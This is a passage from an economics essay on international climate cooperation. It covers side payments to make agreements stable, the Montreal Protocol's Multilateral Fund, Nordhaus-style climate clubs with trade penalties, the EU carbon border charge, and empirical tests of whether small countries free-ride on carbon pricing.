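Finus and McGinty find that with payments a stable agreement always has at least three members and can often include every country. Its size depends mostly on how unevenly the benefits of abatement are spread. If every country has the same benefit, a stable agreement has three members, however much their costs differ. If one country gets 65 per cent of the world's benefit and another gets 30 per cent, everyone joins whatever the costs are. If costs are equal, everyone joins when one country gets about 71 per cent of the benefit.

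In one of Finus and McGinty's examples, one of three countries gets 97 per cent of the benefit and has steep abatement costs, while the other two can abate cheaply but hardly benefit. The gain from full cooperation over none is about 37 times as large as among three identical countries. Payments make full cooperation stable, and without payments fewer than three countries would join. Finus and McGinty believe that climate change resembles this case and argue that negotiators should put more effort into designing compensation.

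Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements - Stability with Transfers among Countries*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They simulate equal numbers of two types of country, which differ only in how much they suffer from pollution. Payments can bring in many low-damage countries, but the agreement never includes more than two high-damage ones. The difference in damage also has to be enormous. In one set of simulations, a single high-damage country can keep ten low-damage countries in the agreement if its damage is about 22 times theirs. Two high-damage countries can do so only if their damage is about 381 times as high.

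The enlarged agreement achieves very little. With a hundred countries of each type, world emissions are 199.7 without payments and 199.1 with them, a fall of 0.3 per cent. If all two hundred countries cooperated, emissions would be about 154 under the same formulas.

Diamantoudi and colleagues stress that their damage curve gets steeper as pollution rises, while most earlier studies use a straight line. The steeper curve makes cooperation harder, because outsiders pollute more when members pollute less. But it isn't the main reason for the difference in results, since the straight-line model gives nearly the same result when applied to their two types of country.

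Suppose a hundred countries each value a unit of abatement at 1, another hundred value it at almost nothing, and all have the same costs. Two countries from the first group can pay the entire second group to join, but the agreement would not hold with a third payer. With two payers, each member abates 2 units, because a unit is worth 2 to the payers combined. World abatement rises from 100 to 302, compared with 20,000 under full cooperation. The new members comply, but the agreement requires little of them because 98 of the hundred countries that care about the problem are outside it.

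In Finus and McGinty's best cases, one or two countries suffer most of the harm, so when they pay others to abate, they take most of the world's interest into account. In Diamantoudi and colleagues' model, a hundred countries share the harm equally and two of them pay. Climate change is somewhere in between. India has about 18 per cent of the world's people, and the United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so no country or pair of countries comes close to the share that would support a worldwide agreement.

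### The Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its Kigali Amendment of 2016 also cuts hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that do not harm ozone but strongly warm the climate. Industrialised members pay into a Multilateral Fund, in proportions based on the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's UN office, the fund helps developing members meet their obligations under the treaty. Only members have these obligations, so the fund's support depends on membership, much as the model requires.

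The fund covers the agreed extra cost of complying, not the free-rider payoff, but this can be more than enough for a small country. In the example, joining costs the country of 10 an extra 60,000 in abatement, but its people gain 20,000 from the additional abatement, so its net loss is 40,000. If the fund paid the full 60,000, the country would be better off than outside, and the country of 100 would still keep 35,000 of its gain. In the population model, paying the full extra cost suits both sides as long as the newcomer has no more than a third as many people as the existing members.

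The sums are modest. According to the Multilateral Fund, members renew it every three years after an expert panel estimates what developing countries need. Its first budget, for 1991 to 1993, was 160 million dollars. By October 2026 the fund had approved first-stage plans for cutting hydrofluorocarbons in 91 countries for a total of 174.5 million dollars, about 2 million each. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all members had met their initial targets.

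That record is encouraging, but it is unclear how much of it is due to the money, because the protocol also restricts trade with countries that stay out, which gives them a separate reason to join. The timing of two accessions more strongly suggests that the money mattered. India and China stayed out until members agreed in 1990 to create the fund, and China then joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both have large populations, but they were poor and used little of the chemicals at the time.

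Donors have become less generous. The budget for 2024 to 2026 was just under a billion dollars, the largest until then, according to IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. In November 2026, members agreed on 695 million for the next three years. Of this, 335 million is unspent money from earlier budgets and 360 million is new. The expert panel had estimated the need at between 1.23 and 1.69 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the talks. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought the sum did not reflect what countries would need. If the estimates are right, the fund will cover between 41 and 57 per cent of the cost. In the example, paying 57 per cent of the extra cost would give the small country 34,200, too little to make it join.

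### Climate finance

Under the Paris Agreement, developed countries are to provide money to developing ones, and in 2024 governments set a goal of at least 300 billion dollars a year by 2035. Individual funds receive much less. MGN's *Global Environment Fund Secures $3.9 Billion in Pledges* (2026) reports that donors promised 3.9 billion dollars over four years to a fund that supports environmental projects in developing countries.

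This money does little to reward membership, because belonging to the Paris Agreement imposes no burden that a payment would have to offset. The funds mostly pay for particular projects, and a country doesn't have to accept a tougher national target to get funding. The closest match to the model's bargain is the conditional pledge, in which a developing country promises deeper cuts if it receives outside support.

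Part of the money is for adaptation, such as sea walls and hardier crops. A wind farm in Gambia benefits the donors a little by reducing emissions, but a sea wall there protects only Gambians. In the model, a donor concerned only with its own people would pay for the wall only if Gambia agreed to something else in exchange.

Donors decide for themselves how much to give to most climate funds, whereas the Montreal Protocol divides the bill by a formula. Third World Network reports that at a 2026 board meeting of the Green Climate Fund, the largest of these funds, the speaker for the least developed countries said a separate fund for them should not be short of resources if donors really saw them as a priority. The UN climate conference in Antalya in November 2026 made some progress on finance, but governments could not agree on its main political statement. UNFCCC's *Strengthening climate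 multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026) lists better access to climate finance among the subjects left for 2027 and beyond.

### Can anyone rely on the money?

A promise to pay is no easier to enforce than a promise to cut emissions. Diamantoudi and colleagues assume that the paying countries are committed to paying. In their model, countries make payments after every country has chosen its emissions, when a payer has the most to gain by keeping its money.

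If the agreement runs for many periods, the threat of losing the small country can enforce the payments without a court. Suppose the country of 100 pays 60,000 at the end of each period, and the country of 10 leaves permanently if the money does not arrive. By defaulting, the larger country saves 60,000 once and gives up its net gain of 35,000 in every later period. It therefore pays if it values a payoff one period later at 63 per cent or more of the same payoff now. This threshold would be 42 per cent for a payment of 40,000 and 95 per cent for a payment of 90,000, so the small country has less reason to believe a larger promise.

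If the payment comes in advance, the small country is tempted to cheat instead of the payer. It could take the 60,000 and keep its target at 10, which would save its people 50,000 in that period. But it would lose its net gain of 20,000 in every later period, so it complies only if it values the next period's payoff at 71 per cent or more of this one's. If the money comes afterwards, the small country has no reason to cheat, because it would lose 60,000 to save 50,000.

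Governments that discount the future at ordinary rates would meet these conditions if payments were annual. A change of government is the greater danger. In 2025, the United States cancelled about $4 billion that earlier administrations had promised to the Green Climate Fund. Multi-year budgets like the Multilateral Fund's give recipients some protection, since donors pay in before the projects begin.

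Payment for results also requires someone to measure them. Members of the Montreal Protocol are still trying to explain why the atmosphere contains more HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, than reported emissions account for. The Ozone Secretariat says members could not agree at their November 2026 meeting on where and how to set up more monitoring stations, or on new measures against illegal trade.

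### Holding out for more

Countries that know payment is available have a reason to refuse to join without it. The country of 60 in the earlier example would join the country of 100 even without payment, since it would gain 60,000. If the two split their joint surplus equally, it would receive a further 180,000 in payment. A government that expected such a split would be foolish to join before negotiating.

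A country can also get a larger payment by appearing to care less about abatement. If the country of 10 persuaded the others that its people valued abatement only half as much as everyone else, the smallest payment that would seem to compensate it for joining would rise from 40,000 to 47,500. The payers can't easily check such a claim, because how much a government values abatement depends partly on politics.

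The payers are also tempted to free-ride on each other. Suppose two countries of 50 are trying to bring in the country of 10. Each would gain 47,500 if the small country joined, so either would pay the full 40,000 if it had to, but each would rather the other did. Diamantoudi and colleagues attribute the failure of payments to attract more high-damage countries to this kind of temptation. With payments in place, a country that joins has to help pay for the others.

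Such bargaining can delay an agreement, but it doesn't have to prevent one. Eyckmans and Finus's result means that members can divide the surplus however they like without destabilizing the agreement, as long as each gets at least its free-rider payoff. A rule fixed in advance leaves much less to argue about. The Montreal Protocol's formula sets each donor's share, and paying recipients their agreed costs gives them less to gain from refusing than an equal split of the surplus would.

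## Trade penalties and benefits reserved for members

An agreement's members cannot keep outsiders from enjoying a more stable climate, but they can withhold other things, such as cheap access to their markets. If staying out costs each inhabitant of a country T, a country of P people gains by joining members with R people when

RP + T ≥ R²/2

The other two terms are the gain from the others' extra effort and the loss from the country's own tougher target. For the country of 10 and the coalition of 100, the gain is 1,000 and the loss is 5,000, so T must be at least 4,000. The calculation is the same whether T is a penalty on outsiders or a benefit that only members receive.

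A country of 30 would need a penalty of 2,000 per head to bring it in, and a country of 50 would need none. Smaller countries need larger penalties, but even a country with hardly any people loses no more than 5,000 per head from the tougher target. A penalty of 5,000 per head would therefore bring in a country of any size.

Penalties can hold together agreements that payments cannot. Eleven equal countries of 10 people each do not produce enough welfare to give each member what it could get by leaving. A penalty of 4,000 per person lowers the free-rider payoff from 10,050 to 6,050, the same as each person gets by staying, so all eleven countries stay. If the threat works, the members lose nothing by it because they never have to impose the penalty.

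With a penalty, however, the severity of the harm affects who joins. Worse climate damage raises a small country's net cost of joining but does not make market access more valuable. If damage were twice as severe, joining would cost the country of 10 four times as much, and the penalty would have to rise to 16,000. Modest targets lower the required penalty. If members counted only half of the benefit to each other, a penalty of 750 would be enough.

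### Why openness can outweigh size

A trade penalty usually costs a small country more per head than a large one. Suppose trade between the country of 10 and the coalition of 100 is balanced. That trade is then worth ten times as much per head in the small country. If tariffs cost each side the same fraction of it, a trade war that costs each person in the small country 4,000 costs each person in the coalition 400.

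Large economies also do a larger share of their trade at home. Exports equal about a tenth of output in the United States but exceed output in Singapore, which re-exports many goods. In the example, the country of 10 needs a penalty per head twice as large as the country of 30. If incomes per head are equal, the smaller country is still easier to persuade if it sells more than twice as large a share of its output to the coalition.

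Who pays the tariff also depends on the exporting country's size. A small country has to lower its price to keep customers who can buy elsewhere. A large country supplies so much of the coalition's market that the tariff raises prices there, so the coalition's own buyers pay part of it. A large country can also hurt the coalition by retaliating.

A small country that is open to trade may achieve little by taxing carbon alone, because factories can move to countries with laxer rules, a shift that economists call carbon leakage. Schroeder and Stracca find in *Carbon leakage and international cooperation* that carbon taxes reduce the emissions produced inside a country, but in countries that are more open to trade they have no significant effect on the emissions caused by what people there consume. A small open economy may achieve more if its main trading partners also tax carbon.

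### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus designed a climate club that penalizes non-members through trade. Members agree on a minimum carbon price, such as 25 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide, which each can reach with a tax, tradable permits or both. They also charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, however much carbon went into making them. Nordhaus rejected tariffs based on carbon content because they would affect too few emissions. Coal-fired power stations, for example, are a major source of American emissions, but the United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity.

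Club members fix the carbon price in advance, so a newcomer's loss does not grow with the membership as it does under the joint-welfare rule. Each new member still increases the penalty, so one accession can lead to others. But existing members no longer do more when a country joins, so the term RP disappears. With a fixed target of 110, the country of 10 needs a penalty of 5,000 instead of 4,000.

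Nordhaus simulated 15 regions, including the United States, the European Union, China and India, and tried four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. He counted a club as stable only if no group of regions could do better by joining or leaving together, which is a stricter test than checking each region separately.

| Carbon price per ton | Cut in world emissions if all join | Which tariffs bring regions in |
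|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Very low tariffs bring in all or most regions |
| $25 | 18% | 1 per cent brings in nine regions, and about 2 per cent brings in all 15 |
| $50 | 36% | 2 per cent brings in about three, with no stable membership; 6 per cent brings in 13 |
| $100 | 72% | Even 10 per cent does not bring in all regions |

No region joins at any of these prices without a tariff. Medium tariffs achieve less at a carbon price of 100 dollars than at 50, because most regions prefer the penalty to the cost of joining, and the few that join make up too small a market for the penalty to hurt. Nordhaus attributes this to the same cause as in the population model, that the cost of cooperation rises steeply with the damage from a ton of carbon while the cost of losing trade does not.

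In his example, if all other high-income countries belonged to a club with a price of 25 dollars and no tariff, the United States would lose 8.2 billion dollars a year by joining. With a tariff of 4 per cent, it would gain 44.1 billion. Of the 52.3 billion difference, 15.6 billion comes from escaping the tariff and 36.7 billion from charging it on the remaining outsiders.

The larger of these two amounts shrinks as outsiders join. It also depends on foreign exporters lowering their prices to absorb the tariff. Economists who studied the 2018 US tariffs found that American buyers paid nearly all of the cost, at least at first. If that is typical, the penalty would hurt members too, and outsiders would have more reason to doubt that members would impose it.

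Across the 40 combinations with a tariff, Canada joins in 88 per cent, the European Union in 83, the United States in 70, China in 63, India in 53 and South Africa in 45. Size does not explain this ranking, since Canada and South Africa both have small economies compared with the United States, yet they rank first and last. Nordhaus expects regions to join if they trade a lot, suffer a lot from climate change, can cut emissions cheaply and emit little per dollar of output, whereas South Africa emits a great deal per dollar.

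The simulation does not test the smallest countries directly, because it groups them. Sub-Saharan Africa, for example, decides as a single region.

### The order of joining

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, drop this assumption. Their model covers 19 economies and 18 industries and uses 2014 data. A core group first commits to a carbon price, and the others then decide whether to join. Members trade freely with each other and charge outsiders the trade taxes that benefit the members most, equivalent to a tariff of about 17 per cent on a typical product. Outsiders respond with their own trade taxes.

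Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest carbon price at which every economy still joins. If only the European Union commits at the start, that price is 36 dollars a ton and world emissions fall by 13.4 per cent. If the United States is also in the core, the price rises to 53 dollars and emissions fall by 18.6 per cent. With China as well, the figures are 89 dollars and 28.0 per cent. If every country charged for the full damage a ton does worldwide, which Farrokhi and Lashkaripour put at 156 dollars, emissions would fall by 41.0 per cent.

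They find the members by repeating one calculation. In each round, they work out which outsiders would gain by joining the club as it then stands, and add them. With the European Union and the United States as the core and a price of 53 dollars, the economies join in this order:

| Round | Economies that join |
|---|---|
| 1 | Brazil, Canada, South Korea, Türkiye, rest of Eurasia |
| 2 | Russia, rest of the Americas |
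| 3 | Africa |
| 4 | Japan, Mexico, Saudi Arabia |
| 5 | China, Indonesia, rest of Asia and Oceania, rest of the Middle East |
| 6 | Australia, India |

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour use trade ties to explain the order in which economies join. Those with close ties to the core join first, and their membership makes staying out more costly for the next group. Mexico does not fit this explanation well, because it sells most of its exports to the United States but joins only in the fourth round.

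The order in which economies join gives limited support to the idea that small economies join first. The five that join in the first round each produce less than 3 per cent of world output, and the two largest outsiders, China and Japan, join late. But Indonesia, Australia and India also produce less than 3 per cent each, and they join last or nearly last.

The results depend on how much each government is assumed to care about the climate. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour infer this from the environmental taxes that governments collect. By this measure, the European Union accounts for 53 of the 156 dollars of perceived damage and the United States for less than 7. In the model, the United States still joins a club led by the European Union alone, to protect its own trade. *The Club Approach* (2017), which uses a different kind of simulation, also finds that fewer than five major actors can start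 a club that eventually reduces global emissions effectively, provided they are the right ones.

Farrokhi, Lashkaripour and Taheri (2025), in *A Framework for Integrating Climate Goals into Trade Agreements*, give another reason to tie market access to carbon pricing. The countries that benefit most from trade agreements also produce more trade-related emissions, so the threat of losing access would be strongest for the countries where it could reduce emissions most.

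### The EU's carbon border charge

The European Union already links trade to carbon through its carbon border adjustment mechanism. It began in 2023 with a trial period in which importers only reported emissions, and the charge took effect in 2026. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) lists steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen as the goods it covers. Importers pay roughly what a European producer would pay for the same emissions under the EU's carbon market. The charge is still low because European producers receive many of their permits free, and it rises as the EU withdraws them.

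On 1 December 2026, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to extend the charge from January 2028 to 417 products that contain a lot of steel, iron or aluminium, such as simple manufactured parts. The agreement also allows temporary exemptions in serious and unforeseen circumstances. The member states and the Parliament still have to formally adopt the agreement.

A country can avoid the charge with a narrower carbon price than it would need to avoid a club penalty. Suppose the EU's carbon price is 80 euros a ton and an exporting country charges its steelworks 30. The importer pays the remaining 50, because the EU deducts carbon prices paid abroad. The exporting country could raise its own price to 80 without hurting its sales in Europe, and its treasury would collect the money instead of the EU. It would only have to charge the plants that export to Europe,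 whereas a club penalty applies to everything a country sells, and the country escapes it only by pricing carbon throughout its economy.

The stated purpose also differs. The Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) describes the charge as a tool to prevent carbon leakage and promote decarbonisation worldwide. Schmidt and colleagues recommend border charges where governments hold back because they fear losing industry to competitors, and trade sanctions where the main problem is free-riding.

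Border charges do little to remedy free-riding in Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model. Even if every government sets the border taxes that suit it best, world emissions fall by only a further 1.3 per cent, or 3.4 per cent of the additional cut that full cooperation would bring. This is partly because many emissions come from goods and services that never cross a border. Lower demand for fossil fuels also makes them cheaper, so countries without a carbon price burn more. Finally, a tax based on an industry's average emissions gives a single firm no reason to cut its own, though this applies less to the EU's charge, which uses each plant's own emissions where possible.

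The charge does reserve one benefit for members. It exempts goods from Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland because these countries belong to the EU's carbon market or have linked their own to it. All four had done so before the charge existed, so the exemption did not persuade them to join, but it gives them a reason to stay.

Other small exporters have mostly sought exemptions or introduced modest carbon prices. Serbia began taxing its large emitters in January 2026, at a rate far below the EU's carbon price. In Ukraine, the European Business Association has urged the government to negotiate harder for special terms, according to Finance.ua's *EBA закликає посилити роботу над спеціальними умовами CBAM для України*. Larger economies have been more confrontational. In October 2026 the United States began investigating the EU's carbon border charge as a possible trade barrier, according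 to Euronews' *US probes EU carbon border tax over potential trade barriers* (2026). The argument about size and retaliation predicts this contrast, but these few cases are not enough to establish that the argument is correct.

### Retaliation, trade law and poor exporters

In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, every economy joins even though outsiders are free to tax the members' trade, which partly answers the objection that outsiders would retaliate. But the governments in the model compare only economic gains and losses. Real governments may resist what they see as coercion even when giving in would leave them better off economically, and they can retaliate in ways other than tariffs. Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026) described that danger over a charge much narrower than a club tariff. Nordhaus warns that a club would be worth having only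 if its benefits were clear enough to justify the risk to open trade.

Trade law is a second obstacle. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally require a country to treat all its trading partners alike, but a uniform tariff on outsiders treats them worse than members. Nordhaus thinks it unwise to stretch the existing exceptions and proposes "climate amendments" that would allow the tariff and forbid retaliation. However, an amendment to the rule on equal treatment takes effect only when every WTO member accepts it, so the countries facing the penalty would have a veto.

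*A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) tries to work within the existing rules instead. It relies on a ruling about American restrictions on imported shrimp, in which the WTO's judges required the United States to accept goods from countries that protected the environment by different means. The proposed club therefore lets members cut emissions with any kind of regulation, including a carbon price. Its designers admit that it raises unsettled legal questions, but expect a WTO panel to uphold it.

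The objection that border charges burden poor exporters is harder to answer. *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), a chapter of the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report, says that India, South Africa and other developing countries have objected to the EU setting a carbon price for their exports without their agreement. It adds that some of them could gain an advantage by producing low-carbon goods, but only if they have affordable capital, clean energy and capable institutions. Countries that lack these have fewer ways to avoid the charge.

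Nordhaus replies that most regions gain from a club compared with having no cooperation at all. In his simulations, regions lose in about 12 per cent of cases, and the losers are mainly South Africa and the group he calls Eurasia. He would also exempt low-income countries until they reached middle-income status. The WTO-compatible proposal offers poorer countries lower tariffs and later deadlines. Such exemptions reduce the harm but leave more emissions outside the agreement.

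Payments are another way to discourage free-riding, though Nordhaus rejects them. He argues that if a majority can decide how to share the gains, it can always propose a new division at the expense of the rest, so no agreement lasts. A sharing rule fixed in advance would avoid this problem. *Climate clubs and carbon border adjustments*, a summary of Lashkaripour's research, describes redistribution as necessary to keep countries whose gains from trade would otherwise shrink under carbon pricing.

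A coalition can also combine payments with penalties. In the example, a penalty of 4,000 per head forces the country of 10 to accept 6,050 per head instead of the 10,050 it would get as an outsider facing no penalty. If the coalition threatened a penalty of 2,000 per head and offered a payment of 2,000 per head, the country would still have reason to join, and each of its people would get 8,050. The payment would cost the coalition 20,000 of the 95,000 it gains when the country joins.

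## Do smaller countries do less about climate change?

In the model, a government acting alone sets a carbon price proportional to its country's population, or to national output in Nordhaus's version. An agreement would widen the gap between large and small countries' prices, because only the largest countries would join and raise theirs. India would charge about four times as much as the United States if it acted alone, and about eight times as much in an agreement with China.

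Schmidt and colleagues use this prediction to look for free-riding in real policies. Lax climate policy alone doesn't prove free-riding, because a government may also hold back to protect its industries or please voters and lobbyists. But if governments cared about the whole world's welfare, their carbon prices would not vary with country size. If small countries charge less than large ones, other things being equal, that points to free-riding.

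Schmidt and colleagues illustrate the prediction with three countries that have similar incomes per head. Based on population, the American carbon price should be about 2.6 times Japan's and 33 times Sweden's. In 2020 the average price per ton was 0.73 dollars in the United States, 1.93 dollars in Japan and 67.40 dollars in Sweden, the reverse of the predicted order. To be 33 times Sweden's price, the American price would have had to be more than 2,200 dollars.

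### The test on 195 countries

To compare all countries, Schmidt and colleagues used emissions-weighted carbon prices, mostly from 2020, compiled by the economist Geoffroy Dolphin. According to Our World in Data, researchers weight the carbon price in each sector, such as electricity or road transport, by the sector's share of the country's emissions. Emissions that face no price count as zero, so a high tax on a small part of the economy produces a low average, and a country without a carbon price has an average of zero.

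Across all 195 countries, each additional percentage point of the world's population was associated with a carbon price 22 cents lower (p = 0.49). If size had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about half the time. Schmidt and colleagues also found no significant relationship when they excluded China and India, when they looked only at 45 European countries, or when they kept only the 40 countries that had a carbon price.

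Schmidt and colleagues then checked whether other differences between those 40 countries were hiding an effect of size. They controlled for income per head, carbon dioxide emissions per head, quality of government, the share of fossil fuels in energy use, the share of industry in the economy, air pollution and expected climate damage per head. They left out public awareness of climate change because it was so closely correlated with quality of government, but including it did not change the result. Many countries lacked some of this data, so the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. Dropping the incomplete countries instead made no major difference.

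Schmidt and colleagues tested population share alone, with each control added separately, with all the controls, and with all but one. Its coefficient was slightly negative or close to zero every time, and never significant. Population share alone explained about 5 per cent of the variation in prices. They conclude that the data do not support the free-rider hypothesis and that other obstacles may matter more.

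### What the test can rule out

A coefficient near zero could mean that size has no effect or that the test is too imprecise to find one. To tell which, we need to know how large the effect should be. In the model, a country's price is its share of the world's population times the worldwide damage from one more ton. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour use 156 dollars for that damage, so each percentage point of population should add 1.56 dollars to the price. The published coefficient and p-value imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.85 to 0.41. The full sample is precise enough to rule out the predicted effect, unless governments put the worldwide damage from a ton below about 41 dollars.

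But nearly all of that precision comes from China and India, which account for about nine-tenths of the variation in population share. Neither had a national carbon market in 2020. Without them, the margin of error would be more than three times as wide, and an effect of 1.56 dollars could easily go undetected. The finding that the result holds without them is therefore weaker support than it seems.

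Most countries had a carbon price of zero, so a straight-line regression fits poorly, but the zeros are mostly what free-riding predicts. The median country has 0.11 per cent of the world's people, so its predicted price is about 17 cents a ton, hardly enough to justify setting up a tax. The evidence against free-riding comes from large countries that charge less than predicted and from small countries that charge more, such as Sweden, whose predicted price is about 20 cents.

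Leaving out the zeros creates a different problem. Small countries that do nothing drop out, so a small country gets into the sample of 40 only if its government does more than the theory predicts. This could hide a real effect of size. The controls don't help, because Schmidt and colleagues apply them only to this sample.

The European Union's carbon market distorts the comparison in the same direction. Most of the 40 countries are European, and most of those share one permit price that their governments set together. Malta has about half a million people, but its power stations pay the same permit price as Germany's. In the model, the Union is a single party of 450 million people, so counting Malta's price as Malta's own decision makes small countries look more ambitious than they are.

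The shared EU market cannot explain the whole result, because some small countries had high carbon taxes before it began in 2005. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, Sweden in 1991 and Denmark in 1992. Finland and Sweden introduced theirs before they joined the EU.

Carbon prices also leave out subsidies and regulation, which large countries have used heavily. The United States has subsidised clean energy through tax credits, and China has directed large investments into solar panels, wind turbines and electric cars. Counting these policies would raise the measured effort of large countries and might reveal some effect of size. It would not produce the proportional effect in the model, because American subsidies do not amount to a carbon price of 2,200 dollars a ton.

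Some carbon taxes overstate how much a government is doing for the climate. Sweden introduced its tax as part of a reform that cut income taxes, so the government also wanted the revenue.

Finally, population may be the wrong measure of size. If climate damage is proportional to income, India's predicted price falls from about 28 dollars to about 6, and its lack of a carbon price in 2020 is less surprising. Schmidt and colleagues control for income per head, but this is not the same as measuring size by output, because in Nordhaus's version income multiplies the effect of population. His version fits the United States poorly, since it predicts that the largest economy should have the highest carbon price in the world, at about 40 dollars.

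Most of these weaknesses would hide an effect of size. The test is therefore good evidence against prices proportional to population, but it doesn't rule out a weaker tendency for large countries to do more.

### Carbon prices in 2026

Carbon pricing has spread since 2020, and the largest countries have begun to catch up. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon taxes and trading systems, which cover just over 29 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions at an average price of nearly 21 dollars a ton. India and Viet Nam made the most significant moves in the past year. ICAP, a partnership of governments that run or plan carbon markets, also finds in *Emissions Trading Worldwide* (2026) that large and middle-sized emerging economies are driving the growth in new systems.

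The table compares the prediction with 2026 prices and coverage from the World Bank's *Carbon Pricing Dashboard*. The last column multiplies the main price by the share of greenhouse gas emissions it covers. This gives a rough upper estimate, because some covered emissions face lower rates. The predictions use population and a damage figure of 156 dollars a ton.

| Party | Share of world population | Predicted price per ton | Main price in 2026 | Average over all emissions |
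|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 17.8% | $28 | none listed yet | – |
| China | 17.0% | $27 | $12 | $6 |
| European Union | 5.4% | $8 | $85 | $31 |
| United States | 4.2% | $7 | no national price | – |
| Indonesia | 3.5% | $5 | $1 | under $1 |
| Japan | 1.5% | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| South Korea | 0.6% | $1 | $10 | $8 |
| Denmark | 0.07% | $0.11 | $116 | $74 |

The Union's figure covers only the shared market, and Denmark's covers only its national tax. Japan also started a national carbon market in 2026, but it has no price yet. Sweden still has one of the highest carbon taxes in the world, at 134 euros a ton in 2026, according to the IEA's *Government Bill 1990/91:19*.

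China's carbon market has grown quickly since 2021, when it began with power stations, and now includes steel, cement and aluminium. A Chinese official said that it covers more than 65 per cent of the country's carbon dioxide emissions (Global Times, *China's cumulative carbon emission trading volume exceeds 1 billion tonnes*, 2026). The World Bank's figure is lower, at 52 per cent, because it also counts other greenhouse gases.

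The price has not risen steadily, however. LSEG's *H1 2026 China ETS Supply, Demand & Price Update* (2026) reports that it averaged 62 yuan in 2025, down from 96 yuan in 2024, and the World Bank lists it at 80 yuan in 2026. China also gives firms free permits in proportion to their output, so the market does not yet limit total emissions. The government plans to introduce an absolute limit.

India's carbon market started in 2026. Down To Earth's *India among biggest new carbon markets* (2026) reports that it covers around 490 industrial sites in seven sectors, which emit about 477 million tons. That is only 11 per cent of India's emissions.

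These changes would move the test's negative coefficient closer to zero but would not produce the predicted effect. If China's price had been 6 dollars in 2020 and nothing else had changed, the coefficient would have been slightly below zero instead of −0.22, still far from 1.56.

The European Union's price comes closest to Nordhaus's prediction. The Union produces about a sixth of the world's output, so the predicted average price is about 26 dollars, and the price in its market alone is about 31. China produces a similar share but charges about 6 dollars. The United States is furthest from the prediction because it has only state and regional markets, such as California's, where a permit costs 29 dollars. One match among the three largest economies is weak support for the theory.

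### Pledges and withdrawals

Pledges under the Paris Agreement do not show small countries holding back either. China has promised to cut its emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035. The European Union has promised a cut of 66.25 to 72.5 per cent from 1990 levels. The Marshall Islands, with about 40,000 people, has promised a cut of 58 per cent from 2010 levels. In the model, a country that small would do almost nothing on its own.

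Only 13 parties submitted their pledges by the February 2025 deadline. They included small countries such as Andorra, Saint Lucia and the Marshall Islands, but not China, India or the European Union. This is weak evidence, because most parties are small, so any group of 13 would probably include several small ones.

Pledged percentage cuts are also a poor measure of effort. A cut from 1990 levels is easier for a country whose heavy industry closed in the 1990s, and a cut from peak emissions depends on how high the peak is. India's pledge for 2030 is to reduce emissions per unit of output, so its total emissions can keep rising. Many small developing countries make part of their pledge conditional on foreign support. A government can promise more than it intends to do. Carbon prices are better evidence because firms and households pay them.

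Because parties to the Paris Agreement set their own pledges, small countries have little to gain by leaving it. The most prominent country to leave is the United States, which left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Its president changed in those years, while its population and exposure to climate damage stayed almost the same. ICAP cites the latest withdrawal as an example of how quickly the political basis of climate policy can shift, and notes that the carbon markets run by American states have survived it.

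### Free-riding or domestic conflict

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger think such changes of government show that climate policy depends mainly on conflict within countries over who pays. Coal companies, their workers and other heavy users of fossil fuels stand to lose, while other groups benefit, and policy changes when one side gains political power. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2018) reviewed statistics, archives and interviews with officials and found little evidence for free-riding compared with the theory's influence. If free-riding were decisive, Aklin and Mildenberger argue, governments would make their policies depend on what others do, and would do nothing without a treaty that prevented free-riding, but they find that governments do neither.

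Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that standard models of collective action do not imply either of these things, so the evidence cannot count against those models. The model of Schmidt and colleagues supports this, since a country without a treaty still abates, and its target does not depend on what others do. If the benefits of abatement were concave, governments would do less when others did more.

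Aklin and Mildenberger replied in the same journal with *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). The title points to a difficulty for the theory's defenders, because if free-riding is compatible with both action and inaction, and with policies that respond to others and policies that don't, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

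The test by Schmidt and colleagues is useful here because the effect of size follows directly from the model, and Kennard and Schnakenberg's objection does not apply to it. Governments could still free-ride but differ in how much they value abatement. In the notation used earlier, a country's price would then be proportional to v times P, where v is its stake in abatement per head. But for this to explain Sweden's price in 2020, a Swede would have to value abatement more than 300 times as much as the average person in the world does. It is easier to believe that the Swedish government was not acting only on its own people's interest in a cooler climate.

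Evidence on coal also favours domestic explanations. Dolphin, Pollitt and Newbery (2016) studied carbon prices from 1990 to 2012 and found that places that got more of their electricity from coal, or where industry was a larger part of the economy, were less likely to introduce a carbon price and set lower ones. The free-rider model does not predict this. In that model, a country sets its carbon price equal to the benefit its own people get from cutting one more ton. A country where cutting emissions is expensive would therefore cut less than a country of equal size where it is cheap, but both would set the same price. Opposition from coal and industrial interests would explain the lower price.

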